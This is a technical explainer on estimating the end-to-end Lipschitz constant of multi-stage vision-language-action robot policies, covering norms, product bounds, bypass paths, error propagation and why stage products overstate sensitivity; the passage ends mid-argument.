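# Estimating the end-to-end Lipschitz constant of a multi-stage robot policy

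## What the sensitivity of a robot policy means as a number

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In much current work on manipulation, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Sensor noise, lighting changes and other factors unrelated to the task can alter the images, so anyone who deploys a policy wants to know how much a small change in the image can change the actions. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For example, if a policy's constant is 5, two images 0.1 apart produce actions at most 0.5 apart.

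The Lipschitz constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century professor of mathematics at Bonn. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the inequality that defines it to his 1864 study of Fourier series; about a decade later he used the inequality to show when a differential equation has exactly one solution. The constant became important for neural networks with the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs that look unchanged to a person but change the network's output.

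A VLA works in stages, so one can estimate a Lipschitz constant for each stage and multiply them to get an end-to-end figure. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) reports such figures for three VLAs. The term "Lipschitz constant" is used for at least three kinds of number, and what one can conclude from a figure depends heavily on which kind it is.

### The constant, global and local

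Take a function f and choose a norm, meaning a rule for the length of a vector, for its inputs and another for its outputs. The function satisfies a Lipschitz condition on a set of inputs if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair x, y in the set. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Usage varies here. Avant and Morgansen (2022), in *On the sensitivity of pose estimation neural networks*, point out that some authors call any L that satisfies the inequality "a" Lipschitz constant, while they themselves keep the term for the smallest one and call every larger value an upper bound. The narrower usage is worth keeping, because an upper bound can be enormous for a function that hardly reacts to anything.

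*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) applies the definition to robots by taking observations as inputs and actions as outputs. This works only if the policy is deterministic. If a policy draws its action at random, two runs on the same image can give different actions at an input distance of zero, so no finite L satisfies the definition. Fixing the noise solves this for many such policies. For example, the flow-based policies that Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) study in *Much Ado About Noising* compute the action deterministically from the observation and an initial noise vector, so when that vector is fixed, the action depends only on the observation.

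The global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs in the input set, while the local constant covers only pairs near a given input and can be far smaller. This difference matters for control because it may be appropriate for a policy to react sharply just before contact and weakly in free space. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues that no single global constant fits all regions of the input space well, so imposing one can keep a policy from reaching the best solution.

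The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function can also be found from its Jacobian J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives at x, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A very small input change δ moves the output by approximately J(x)δ. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value. If the input set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean norms is exactly the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches or approaches anywhere in the set. The function stretches each short step along the line from x to y by no more than that norm, so it cannot stretch the whole distance by more either. Searching only a neighbourhood of one input gives the local constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the link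 between the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant, along with a generalised gradient that handles the kinks in networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through).

### A policy with two pixels

A toy policy makes the differences concrete. It takes two pixel values x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1 with 0 for mid-grey, and sets one velocity:

a = 0.5 tanh(4u), where u = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

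The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, steep at zero and flat at both ends. The Jacobian has a single row, 2(1 − tanh²(4u)) × (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the spectral norm is 2(1 − tanh²(4u)). Its maximum is 2, at u = 0, and this is the global Lipschitz constant. At the input (0.6, 0.8), where u = 1, the curve is nearly flat, and the spectral norm stays below 0.006 within a distance of 0.1. The local constant there is less than 1/300 of the global one.

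Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-hard in general, as Luo and colleagues note, so people publish substitutes. Three of these are easy to compute for the toy policy.

We can prove an upper bound on L without running the policy. The two partial derivatives never exceed 1.2 and 1.6 in absolute value, and a vector's Euclidean length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so L is at most 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. This bound holds for every input, though it is 40% too high.

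We can also measure sensitivity by running the policy. Starting from mid-grey, a step of length 0.1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the action by 0.190, a ratio of 1.90. The same step gives a ratio of 1.55 along x₂ alone, 1.18 along x₁ alone, and exactly 0 in the direction (0.8, −0.6), because u does not change. L must be at least as large as every observed ratio, so the largest, 1.90, is a lower bound on L.

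The average of the four ratios is 1.16. It cannot exceed the largest ratio, so it too lies below L, but how far below depends on which directions the tester tried. The ratio also depends on step size. A step of length 1 in the most sensitive direction moves the action by 0.50, a ratio of 0.50, whereas the short step gave 1.90. The ratio is lower because the action has saturated, meaning that a larger perturbation no longer produces a larger change in action. Saturation lowers measured ratios without making the policy less sensitive to small changes.

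Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, distinguish the same three quantities for trained networks. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs; they also tried ratios between pairs of inputs, but these gave worse estimates. They also track the average Jacobian norm, but consider it insufficient by itself to support claims about the constant. In a small two-dimensional classification problem, their lower bound was 136 and their upper bound 389, while a dense search of a million points gave 144. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound reflects the network's behaviour on realistic data much more faithfully. Their evidence is decent, since Jacobian norms rose by less than a factor of two when they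 mixed the most sensitive images to look for worse ones. The sampled maximum may well describe a network better than the upper bound does, but it doesn't guarantee that no other input is more sensitive.

### From an upper bound to a safe radius

The practical use of an upper bound is a short piece of algebra. Suppose the robot can tolerate an action error of up to τ. If L is an upper bound, then a perturbation δ moves the action by at most L‖δ‖, which stays within τ as long as

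‖δ‖ ≤ τ / L.

Every perturbation inside that radius is harmless to the action, including those nobody has tested. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) calls the corresponding region around a classifier's input a "guarded area".

The argument needs L to be at least as large as the true constant, and the observed ratios fail exactly there. With τ = 0.14 and the toy policy at mid-grey, each candidate for L gives the following radius and the following worst case inside it:

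| Number used as L | Value | Radius 0.14 / L | Largest change in action within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved upper bound | 2.8 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2.0 | 0.070 | 0.136 |
| Largest observed ratio | 1.90 | 0.074 | 0.143 |
| Average observed ratio | 1.16 | 0.121 | 0.225 |

Using the upper bound leaves some of the tolerance unused but stays within the limit of 0.14. Using the largest observed ratio exceeds the limit slightly, and using the average exceeds it by 60%. The largest observed ratio fails here even though the tester tried the worst direction, which is easy to do with two pixels but takes a deliberate search with 150,000 input values.

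An upper bound on the local constant also gives a safe radius, often a much larger one, as long as the radius stays inside the neighbourhood where the bound holds. *RecurJac* (2018) describes one way to get such a bound, by bounding every entry of the Jacobian above and below throughout the neighbourhood.

Some policies choose among discrete options instead of setting a continuous velocity, and for them the tolerance is the gap between the two highest scores. For classifiers, Brau and colleagues give the rule that, in Euclidean norms, the choice cannot change within a radius equal to this gap divided by √2 times L. Their two cautions also apply to robots. First, the certificate establishes that the output is stable, not that it is correct, so a policy that reaches for the wrong cup will do so throughout the radius. Second, robustness and provable robustness are logically independent, so a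 policy whose upper bound on L is too large to prove robustness may still be quite hard to disturb.

### Norms and units

All of these numbers depend on how one measures length. The toy policy has a Lipschitz constant of 2 under the Euclidean norm on the input. If the size of a perturbation is instead the largest change in any single pixel (the maximum norm, written L∞), both pixels can change by the full amount at once, and the same policy has a constant of 2 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 2.8.

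With two pixels the difference is modest, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change is √150,528, or about 388, times its maximum norm. A Euclidean constant of 5 could therefore correspond to anything between 5 and about 1,940 when the input is measured in the maximum norm. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses inequalities between norms to carry guarantees for policies from one norm to another. This conversion is valid, but the factors are large for images.

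Gaussian noise can also have a large Euclidean length even when its standard deviation per pixel value seems small. On a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a length of about 0.2 × 388 = 78, ignoring the clipping of values that fall outside that range. A perturbation that shifts every value by 8/255, a common budget in research on adversarial attacks, has a length of only about 12.

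Random noise, however, spreads over all directions, so noise of length 78 has a typical component of just 0.2 along any given direction. If a policy were linear with a single output, that noise would typically move the output about as far as a step of length 0.2 in the most sensitive direction. This is why a policy can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a faint perturbation computed to disrupt it.

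The constant depends on the units of both the input and the output. Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 divides it by 255, and switching an action from metres to millimetres multiplies it by 1,000. Robot actions usually mix displacements, rotations and a gripper command in one vector, so the vector's Euclidean length combines quantities of different kinds. Avant and Morgansen analyse a further problem with rotations. A rotation is often written as its axis multiplied by its angle. Half turns about opposite axes are the same rotation, but their vectors lie 2π apart. Avant and Morgansen therefore measure the output by the angle between two rotations. That angle is never more than π, so their bound on it is useless once it exceeds π.

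### Three stages, three models

Trinh and colleagues describe a VLA as a chain of three functions:

action = f_a( f_r( f_v(image), instruction ) ).

The vision encoder f_v turns the image into a vector of features. The reasoning module f_r combines those features with the instruction to determine what the robot should do, though some models lack this stage. The action head f_a turns the result into seven numbers that command the arm and gripper. Trinh and colleagues keep the instruction fixed, so end-to-end sensitivity here means the sensitivity of the action to the image. A Lipschitz constant for one of the three functions is called a stage constant. Under conditions on norms and input sets, the product of three proved stage constants is an upper bound on the end-to-end Lipschitz constant.

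The three models differ in their middle stage. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning module and computes its action in a single pass. DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan in text before it acts (chain-of-thought). RD-VLA uses a latent loop, which applies the same network block twelve times to an internal state and writes no text.

| Model | Reasoning | Parameters | Vision-language backbone | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
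| OpenVLA-OFT | none | about 7 billion | Prismatic | small multi-layer network, continuous output |
| DeepThinkVLA | written text | about 3 billion | PaliGemma | discrete action tokens |
| RD-VLA | latent loop, 12 passes | 0.5 billion | Prismatic | single linear layer |

The main weakness of the comparison, as the table also shows, is that each style of reasoning has only one representative, and the representatives differ in size, action head and, in one case, backbone. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the training data also differ.

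Trinh and colleagues ran the models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with four suites (object, spatial, goal and long-horizon) of ten tasks each. They ran five episodes per task with each of three random seeds, and each episode lasted at most 300 steps. Each test condition therefore has twelve data points, one for each combination of suite and seed, and each data point covers 50 episodes. They disturbed one stage at a time. At the action stage, they added random noise to the arm commands. At the reasoning stage, they swapped an object's name in DeepThinkVLA's written plan, a change with no obvious numerical size.

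Trinh and colleagues perturb the image in three ways, which differ in how thoroughly they search for directions to which the policy is sensitive. Gaussian noise involves no search. It adds an independent random number to every pixel value, with standard deviations σ from 0.01 to 0.2. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of an error measure with respect to the pixels and shifts every value by a fixed amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back to within ε of the original. Trinh and colleagues take ten steps of size ε/4, and their main comparison uses ε = 8/255. PGD searches for the worst case, so its ratios should come closest to the Lipschitz constant from below, although they can still fall well short of it if the search stops early or gets stuck. Trinh and colleagues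 computed the FGSM images for RD-VLA on DeepThinkVLA, so these images test RD-VLA in directions chosen to raise another model's error.

The amplification ratio is the Euclidean length of the change in action divided by the stated ε or σ. Trinh and colleagues report its mean, so it is an average observed ratio. The denominator is a per-pixel figure, not the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The same change in action therefore gives a ratio 6.4 times as large under PGD at 8/255 as under Gaussian noise at 0.2, and a ratio of 1 for Gaussian noise on a 224 by 224 colour image amounts to about 1/388, or 0.0026, per unit of Euclidean length.

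## Combining stage constants into one figure

Trinh and colleagues bound the end-to-end sensitivity of a policy by multiplying its stage constants:

‖change in action‖ ≤ L_action × L_reasoning × L_vision × ‖change in image‖.

The proof of this product bound requires four conditions. If any of them fails, the product can be smaller than the true sensitivity, which would make a safe radius computed from it too large to guarantee safety.

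### Why the constants multiply

Let f be one stage, with constant L_f, and let g be the next, with constant L_g. For any two inputs x and y,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

The first line applies the definition of L_g to the points f(x) and f(y), and the second applies the definition of L_f to x and y. So the Lipschitz constant of the two stages together is at most L_g L_f. A third stage adds a third factor by the same argument.

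Suppose the vision stage has a constant of 2, the reasoning stage 0.5 and the action stage 3. An image perturbation of length 0.1 then moves the visual features by at most 0.2, the output of the reasoning stage by at most 0.1 and the action by at most 0.3. The product bound is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so with an action tolerance of 0.14 the safe radius is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047. The reasoning stage halves any disturbance that reaches it. Trinh and colleagues set out to test this intuition, that a policy that reasons before it acts should absorb disturbances. The action may move much less than 0.3, because the next stage may not respond to the direction that the previous stage stretches most.

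### From amplifiers to neural networks

Control engineers multiplied sensitivities in this way decades before anyone did so for neural networks. They used a system's gain, the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. The combined gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their individual gains, and LTH's *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from a control course at Lund University, sets the proof as a two-minute exercise. Zames (1960), in *Nonlinear operators of system analysis*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, defined the gain and studied connected systems. According to the obituary *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), he was interested in systems that nobody can model precisely, such as feedback amplifiers with many stages built from imperfect components.

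Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, showed that the signals in a feedback loop stay bounded if the gain once around the loop is below one. This condition can be far stricter than necessary. In an example from LTH, a linear system with gain 2 is connected in negative feedback with a constant factor K. The condition guarantees stability only for K below 1/2, whereas the Nyquist criterion, which also accounts for the timing of the signals, guarantees it for every nonnegative K.

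A gain compares the size of an output with the size of its input, while a Lipschitz constant compares the difference between two outputs with the difference between their inputs. The two are equal for a linear system but can differ greatly for a nonlinear one. For example, the output of y = u sin(100u) is never larger than its input, so its gain is 1, yet its slope exceeds 90 at some inputs between 0 and 1. Zames also covered differences, in a second set of theorems about continuity rather than boundedness.

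In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the product bound to deep learning, treating each layer as a stage. ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so the constant of a fully connected layer with ReLU units is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. For convolutional layers, they compute the corresponding norm with a Fourier transform. Their bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. None exceeds 11, but their product is about 793,000, before counting the network's normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

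Luo and colleagues state that the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on a feedforward network's Lipschitz constant if no activation function has a Lipschitz constant above 1. Each stage of a VLA is a stack of layers, so one can multiply the layers' bounds within each stage and then multiply the resulting bounds across the stages.

### What the multiplication assumes

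The proof needs four things:

- Every stage constant is an upper bound on how far that stage can stretch a difference.
- The norm on each stage's output is also the norm on the next stage's input.
- Each constant holds on every input that the previous stage can produce, including inputs that result from a perturbation.
- Each stage receives only the previous stage's output.

Measured sensitivities tend to fall short of upper bounds, and the shortfalls compound when the sensitivities are multiplied. If three stages multiply a number by 2, 0.5 and 3, the whole policy multiplies it by 3. If the estimates are each 20% too low (1.6, 0.4 and 2.4), their product is 1.54, about half the true figure. In a real network, the stages' sensitive directions may not line up, so the product of three underestimates could be either above or below the policy's Lipschitz constant.

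Trinh and colleagues report a constant of 8.22 for the reasoning stage of RD-VLA. This is RD-VLA's average amplification ratio under Gaussian noise (4.61) divided by OpenVLA-OFT's (0.56). A ratio between two models' averages is not an upper bound on how much the latent loop can amplify its input.

Measuring the features passed between stages in different norms can be just as damaging. Suppose the vision stage copies one pixel value into 100 features. Its constant is 1 if we measure the features in the maximum norm, because changing the pixel by 0.1 changes every feature by 0.1. Suppose the reasoning stage adds up the 100 features and divides by 10. Its constant is also 1 if we measure the features in the Euclidean norm. The product of the two constants is 1, but changing the pixel by 0.1 changes the sum by 10 and the result by 1, so the true constant for the two stages together is 10.

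Using one norm throughout fixes this. The vision constant becomes 10 in the Euclidean norm, and the reasoning constant becomes 10 in the maximum norm. The second figure follows from a rule for linear layers. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) gives the constant in the maximum norm as the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the weight matrix. The final layer of RD-VLA takes 896 values as input, so confusing the two norms there could introduce an error of up to a factor of √896, or about 30.

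Units also matter, because rescaling the values passed between stages changes the individual stage constants but not their product. Suppose the vision stage delivers features ten times as large and the reasoning stage divides them by ten before using them. The policy computes the same actions, but the vision constant rises from 2 to 20 and the reasoning constant falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This weakens one of Trinh and colleagues' arguments. They find a spectral norm of 0.091 for RD-VLA's final layer and conclude that the amplification must arise further upstream. But the layer may shrink its input only because it has to convert large internal values into small arm commands.

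Testing only on clean data can easily violate the condition on inputs. Suppose the vision stage doubles a pixel value, and the reasoning stage halves its input between −1 and 1 but has a slope of 5 outside that range. With clean pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, the features stay within the range, so a tester finds a reasoning constant of 0.5 and a product of 1. If a perturbation then moves a pixel from 0.5 to 0.7, the feature moves from 1 to 1.4 and the reasoning output from 0.5 to 2.5. The output changes by 2.0, but a constant of 1 would limit the change to 0.2.

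Local constants are therefore safe to multiply only if each stage's neighbourhood contains every input that the perturbation can produce at that stage. In the example with constants 2, 0.5 and 3, consider image perturbations of length up to 0.1. The vision constant must hold within 0.1 of the clean image, the reasoning constant within 0.2 of the clean features, and the action constant within 0.1 of the clean reasoning output. If the reasoning constant has been proved only within 0.15 of the clean features, the product is a proven bound only for image perturbations of length up to 0.075.

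### When information bypasses a stage

The chain also breaks if the action head reads the visual features directly, as well as the output of the reasoning stage. Keep the constants 2, 0.5 and 3, and suppose that the action head has a constant of 4 with respect to the features when the reasoning output stays fixed. Write Δv, Δr and Δa for the changes in features, reasoning output and action, and δ for the change in the image. Then

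‖Δa‖ ≤ 3‖Δr‖ + 4‖Δv‖

≤ (3 × 0.5 + 4) ‖Δv‖

≤ 2 × (0.5 × 3 + 4) ‖δ‖ = 11‖δ‖.

The valid bound is the sum over both paths, which is 11. The path through the reasoning stage contributes 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, and the direct path contributes 2 × 4 = 8, so using 3 as the bound would omit the direct path.

A policy can be this sensitive. Suppose every quantity is a single number and every stage is linear, with v = 2x, r = 0.5v and a = 3r + 4v. Then a = 11x. The chain product of 3 implies that any perturbation up to 0.047 is safe for a tolerance of 0.14, but a perturbation that large would move the action by 0.51. The two paths can also partly cancel. If a = 3r − 4v, then a = −5x, so the bound of 11 is too high, but the chain product is still too low.

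The direct path also limits how much improving the reasoning stage can lower the bound. If the disturbance had no effect on that stage's output, the bound would be zero in a pure chain but still 8 with the direct path.

DeepThinkVLA gives good evidence that such paths exist in actual VLAs. Trinh and colleagues ran it with its written plan left empty, and it still completed 92.7% of the undisturbed tasks, against 93.0% with the plan. An action head that received only the plan could not have done this, so information from the image must reach the actions by another path. The success rate doesn't measure how sensitive the actions are to changes along that path, but multiplying only the constants of the stages that pass through the written plan omits this sensitivity.

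Redefining the stages restores the chain. The reasoning stage now outputs both the reasoning result and the visual features, which pass through unchanged. For each unit of change in the features, this combined output changes by up to √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12 in the Euclidean norm. The action head's constant for the combined input is at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the product is 2 × 1.12 × 5 = 11.2, a slightly looser bound than the sum over paths. The drawback is that the reasoning constant can never be below 1, however well the reasoning itself absorbs disturbances. A reported reasoning constant below 1 is therefore a reason to check whether the action head has any other access to the image.

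Cisse and colleagues give the sum for any network without loops. To find a node's constant, they multiply each input's constant by the node's sensitivity to that input and add the results. Working forwards from the image covers all paths without listing them. Each sensitivity must hold for all values of the other inputs, so the direct constant of 4 must hold for every possible reasoning output. The instruction is also an input to the reasoning stage, but it adds nothing to the sum as long as it stays fixed.

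The most familiar direct paths are residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A block with constant L then contributes a factor of at most 1 + L. Trinh and colleagues account for this in the action head of OpenVLA-OFT, whose bound they compute as

22.67 × (1 + 8.00) × (1 + 8.15) × 0.46,

or 856 before rounding the factors. Multiplying out the two brackets gives 1 + 8.00 + 8.15 + 65.2, one term for each of the four routes through two blocks. Leaving out the direct routes would lower the figure to about 680, and it would no longer be a proved bound.

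Sums of this kind grow quickly with depth. Ten residual blocks whose learned branches each have a constant of 1 already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Cisse and colleagues designed Parseval networks to prevent this growth. They replaced the sums with weighted averages and trained the weight matrices to stay close to orthogonal, which keeps each layer's constant at about 1 or below. On three image classification datasets, these networks were about as accurate as the best networks of the time and more robust to adversarial examples than the same networks without the constraint.

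### Errors that arise inside the stages

So far only the image has changed, and every stage has computed its function exactly. Real stages add their own errors. They may round their output, for example, and a trained network only approximates the function it should compute. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to trace a circle of radius 1 and found that it drew a twelve-cornered polygon, with radius errors of up to 0.08. They argue that such errors persist even within the training data and compound when several trained modules are composed.

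Let e_0 be the size of the error in the image, and let e_k be the distance between the actual output of stage k and the output it would have in an error-free policy. Let ε_k be the largest error that stage k adds itself. Then

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k e_(k−1).

This is because an error-free version of stage k would turn the disturbed input into an output within L_k e_(k−1) of the correct one. The actual output lies within ε_k of that error-free output, so its distance from the correct output is at most L_k e_(k−1) + ε_k.

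For three stages the recursion expands to

e_3 ≤ ε_3 + L_3 ε_2 + L_3 L_2 ε_1 + L_3 L_2 L_1 e_0.

By the time an error reaches a later stage, it has been multiplied by at most the product of the constants of the stages after the one where it arose. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *FlowForge*, a system that predicts fluid flow in stages. Stages in FlowForge can read the values that all earlier stages have written, so the product is valid there only if each constant describes the update of the whole set of values, including those that a stage carries forward unchanged.

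If the pure chain with constants 2, 0.5 and 3 has an image error of 0.01 and each stage adds an error of 0.02, the total error after the vision stage is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. After the reasoning stage it is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, and after the action stage it is at most 0.02 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.14, which equals the tolerance. The table breaks this total down by source and repeats the calculation for the policy with the direct path.

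| Origin of the error | Size | Factor in the chain | Contribution | Factor with direct path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Vision stage | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning stage | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Action stage | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.14 | | 0.30 |

In the chain, the reasoning stage's error matters most, even though that stage has the smallest constant. The constant shrinks errors arriving from the vision stage but not the reasoning stage's own error, which the action stage then triples. With the direct path, the vision stage's error matters most because it reaches the action stage without first being shrunk by the reasoning stage. An engineer who misunderstood how the stages were connected would therefore work on the wrong one, even with the correct constants.

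The contributions are a better basis for such decisions than the factors, because they don't depend on the scale of the features. If a stage's features are scaled up tenfold, their errors also grow tenfold and the factor shrinks to a tenth, so the contribution stays the same. The effect of an improvement also depends on whether it reduces a stage's error or its constant. In the chain, halving the reasoning stage's error lowers the total by 0.03. Halving the vision stage's constant lowers it by only 0.015, because this reduces the contribution of the image error but not that of the vision stage's own error.

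The recursion requires each ε_k to hold on disturbed inputs, since those are what the stage receives. Accuracy on clean test data doesn't establish this, and Rocha and colleagues argue that the errors of trained networks grow once inputs leave the region the training data covers. The error on clean inputs is enough if the distance is split differently, into the trained stage's error on the correct input plus the distance its output moves when the correct input is replaced by the disturbed one. L_k must then be an upper bound for the trained network, not for the ideal function it approximates. This version is usually more practical for a VLA, because engineers can inspect the trained network's weights, whereas nobody can write down the ideal function.

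## Why the product overstates, and how to estimate the whole policy directly

Even a valid product bound can be far too large. Suppose the vision stage multiplies two pixel values by 10 and 0.1 to produce two features, and the reasoning stage multiplies those features by 0.1 and 10, respectively. Each stage has a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But together the stages multiply each pixel value by 10 × 0.1 = 1, which leaves the pixels unchanged, so their combined Lipschitz constant is 1. With a tolerance of 0.14, the product bound guarantees safety only for perturbations up to 0.0014, although every perturbation up to 0.14 is safe.

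### Directions that do not line up

Write V for the matrix of the vision stage, R for that of the reasoning stage, and σ_V and σ_R for their spectral norms. For any image change δ,

‖RVδ‖ ≤ σ_R ‖Vδ‖ ≤ σ_R σ_V ‖δ‖.

The right-hand inequality is an equality only if δ points in a direction that V stretches most, and the left-hand one only if Vδ points in a direction to which R is most sensitive. The product therefore equals the true constant only if the vision stage's most amplified output direction is also the reasoning stage's most sensitive input direction. In the example, these directions are perpendicular. In a chain of three stages, the directions must align at both junctions for the same image change.

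The true constant of the vision and reasoning stages together depends strongly on how far the two features rotate between them. It is 2.2 for a rotation of 1 degree, 17 for 10 degrees, 50 for 30 degrees and 100 for 90 degrees. The product bound is 100 at every angle, because rotation doesn't change lengths.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. RD-VLA's final layer takes in 896 values, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions in that space is typically about 1/√896, or 0.03. The true constant can still be much more than 3% of the product, because a stage may stretch many directions almost equally. If the reasoning stage stretches all directions by the same factor, the product doesn't overstate the stretch at that junction. The overstatement is largest when each stage has a few dominant directions that are poorly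 aligned with those of the next stage.

### Worst inputs that do not occur together

Misalignment needs at least two dimensions, but the product can overstate even when every stage passes on a single number. Suppose the vision stage has a slope of 10 for pixel values from 0 to 0.1, where its output reaches 1, and a slope of 1 from 0.1 to 1. The reasoning stage has a slope of 1 for features below 1 and a slope of 10 above. Each stage has a constant of 10, so the product is again 100. But the true constant is 10, because no pixel value puts both stages in their steep regions. The combined slope is 10 × 1 for pixel values below 0.1 and 1 × 10 for those above.

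The two causes can be separated. Let J_v, J_r and J_a be the Jacobians of the vision, reasoning and action stages, each evaluated at the input that the stage receives for a given image. For a pure chain on a convex set of images,

max ‖J_a‖ × max ‖J_r‖ × max ‖J_v‖

≥ max ( ‖J_a‖ ‖J_r‖ ‖J_v‖ )

≥ max ‖J_a J_r J_v‖ = L,

where every maximum runs over the images in the set. The top line is the product bound. The drop to the middle line comes from worst inputs that don't occur together, and the drop to the bottom line comes from misaligned directions. Replacing global stage constants with local ones narrows only the upper gap. In the diagonal example the stages behave identically at every input, so local constants still give 100.

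### How large the gap is in trained networks

The best-known analysis of this gap, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), treats the layers of a network as the stages. It shows that the product of spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if the activation units between each pair of adjacent layers map the dominant output direction of one layer onto the dominant input direction of the next. ReLU units can only pass or block a value, which limits how well they can align the two directions. For two random directions in high dimension, the most favourable choice of active units raises the cosine between them from nearly 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. If every layer has one strongly dominant direction, the product then overstates the constant by a factor of about π at each junction between layers, which is π⁴, or about 97, for the four junctions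 in a five-layer network.

Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the most improvement one can hope to get by correcting the misalignment. The improvement may be smaller for trained layers because their dominant directions are not independent, as Luo and colleagues also note. The stages of a robot policy could well be better aligned than random stages, since training rewards a vision encoder for strongly expressing whatever the later stages use.

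To measure the gap, Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With only two inputs, a fine grid search finds the Lipschitz constant almost exactly. They also computed SeqLip, their refinement of the product, which accounts for alignment between neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Product divided by grid search |
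|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

Going from 4 to 10 layers multiplies the true constant by 2.6 and the product by 583. SeqLip reduces the ten-layer product by a factor of about 8, but the result is still 144 times the true constant. It treats each pair of layers separately and lets the ReLU units take any on/off pattern, including patterns that no input produces. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million and a SeqLip estimate of 5.5 million, and they leave open whether the true constant is near either figure. Szegedy and colleagues had published layer bounds for the same image classifier, but with different weights.

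Most of this looseness would arise inside the stages of a VLA, which contain dozens of layers, rather than at the two junctions between them. Multiplying three tight stage constants therefore avoids much of it, but this is not guaranteed, since the diagonal example loses a factor of 100 at a single junction.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant, which would avoid the problem, is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. The Jacobian of such a network is M₂ D M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Computing the constant means finding the pattern of active units that gives the Jacobian its largest spectral norm. Twenty units have about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Scaman and Virmaux prove NP-hardness by showing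 that a fast general algorithm would also solve a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard.

### A composed constant measured against its parts

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the constant of a composed map alongside the constants of its two parts, though for an image classifier rather than a robot. The paper presents a defence against adversarial examples for CLIP, a model that matches images with short descriptions. The defence is a loop in which one map uses the image's feature vector to adjust the text embeddings, and the other uses the text embeddings to recompute the feature vector. The composed constant describes how far a change in the feature vector survives one trip around the loop, not how far a change in the image moves the classification.

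Liu and colleagues estimated all three constants by dividing output distances by input distances for pairs of successive states. On undisturbed images, the two maps have mean ratios of 1.393 and 1.033, which multiply to 1.44. The median ratio for the whole loop is 0.000082, about 17,500 times smaller than that product. They attribute the difference to a bottleneck, because the map from image to text can adjust only a few context tokens. This would be misalignment, in which one map amplifies changes that barely affect the other's output.

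There are good reasons to doubt this figure. The same table has a column for the product of the two part constants, and its mean is 0.000146, not 1.44. A mean of products can differ from a product of means, but the two can lie this far apart only if one of the two ratios is tiny for almost every pair. There is also an algebraic problem. If both maps are measured on the same pair of states, then

(output distance / middle distance) × (middle distance / input distance) = output distance / input distance,

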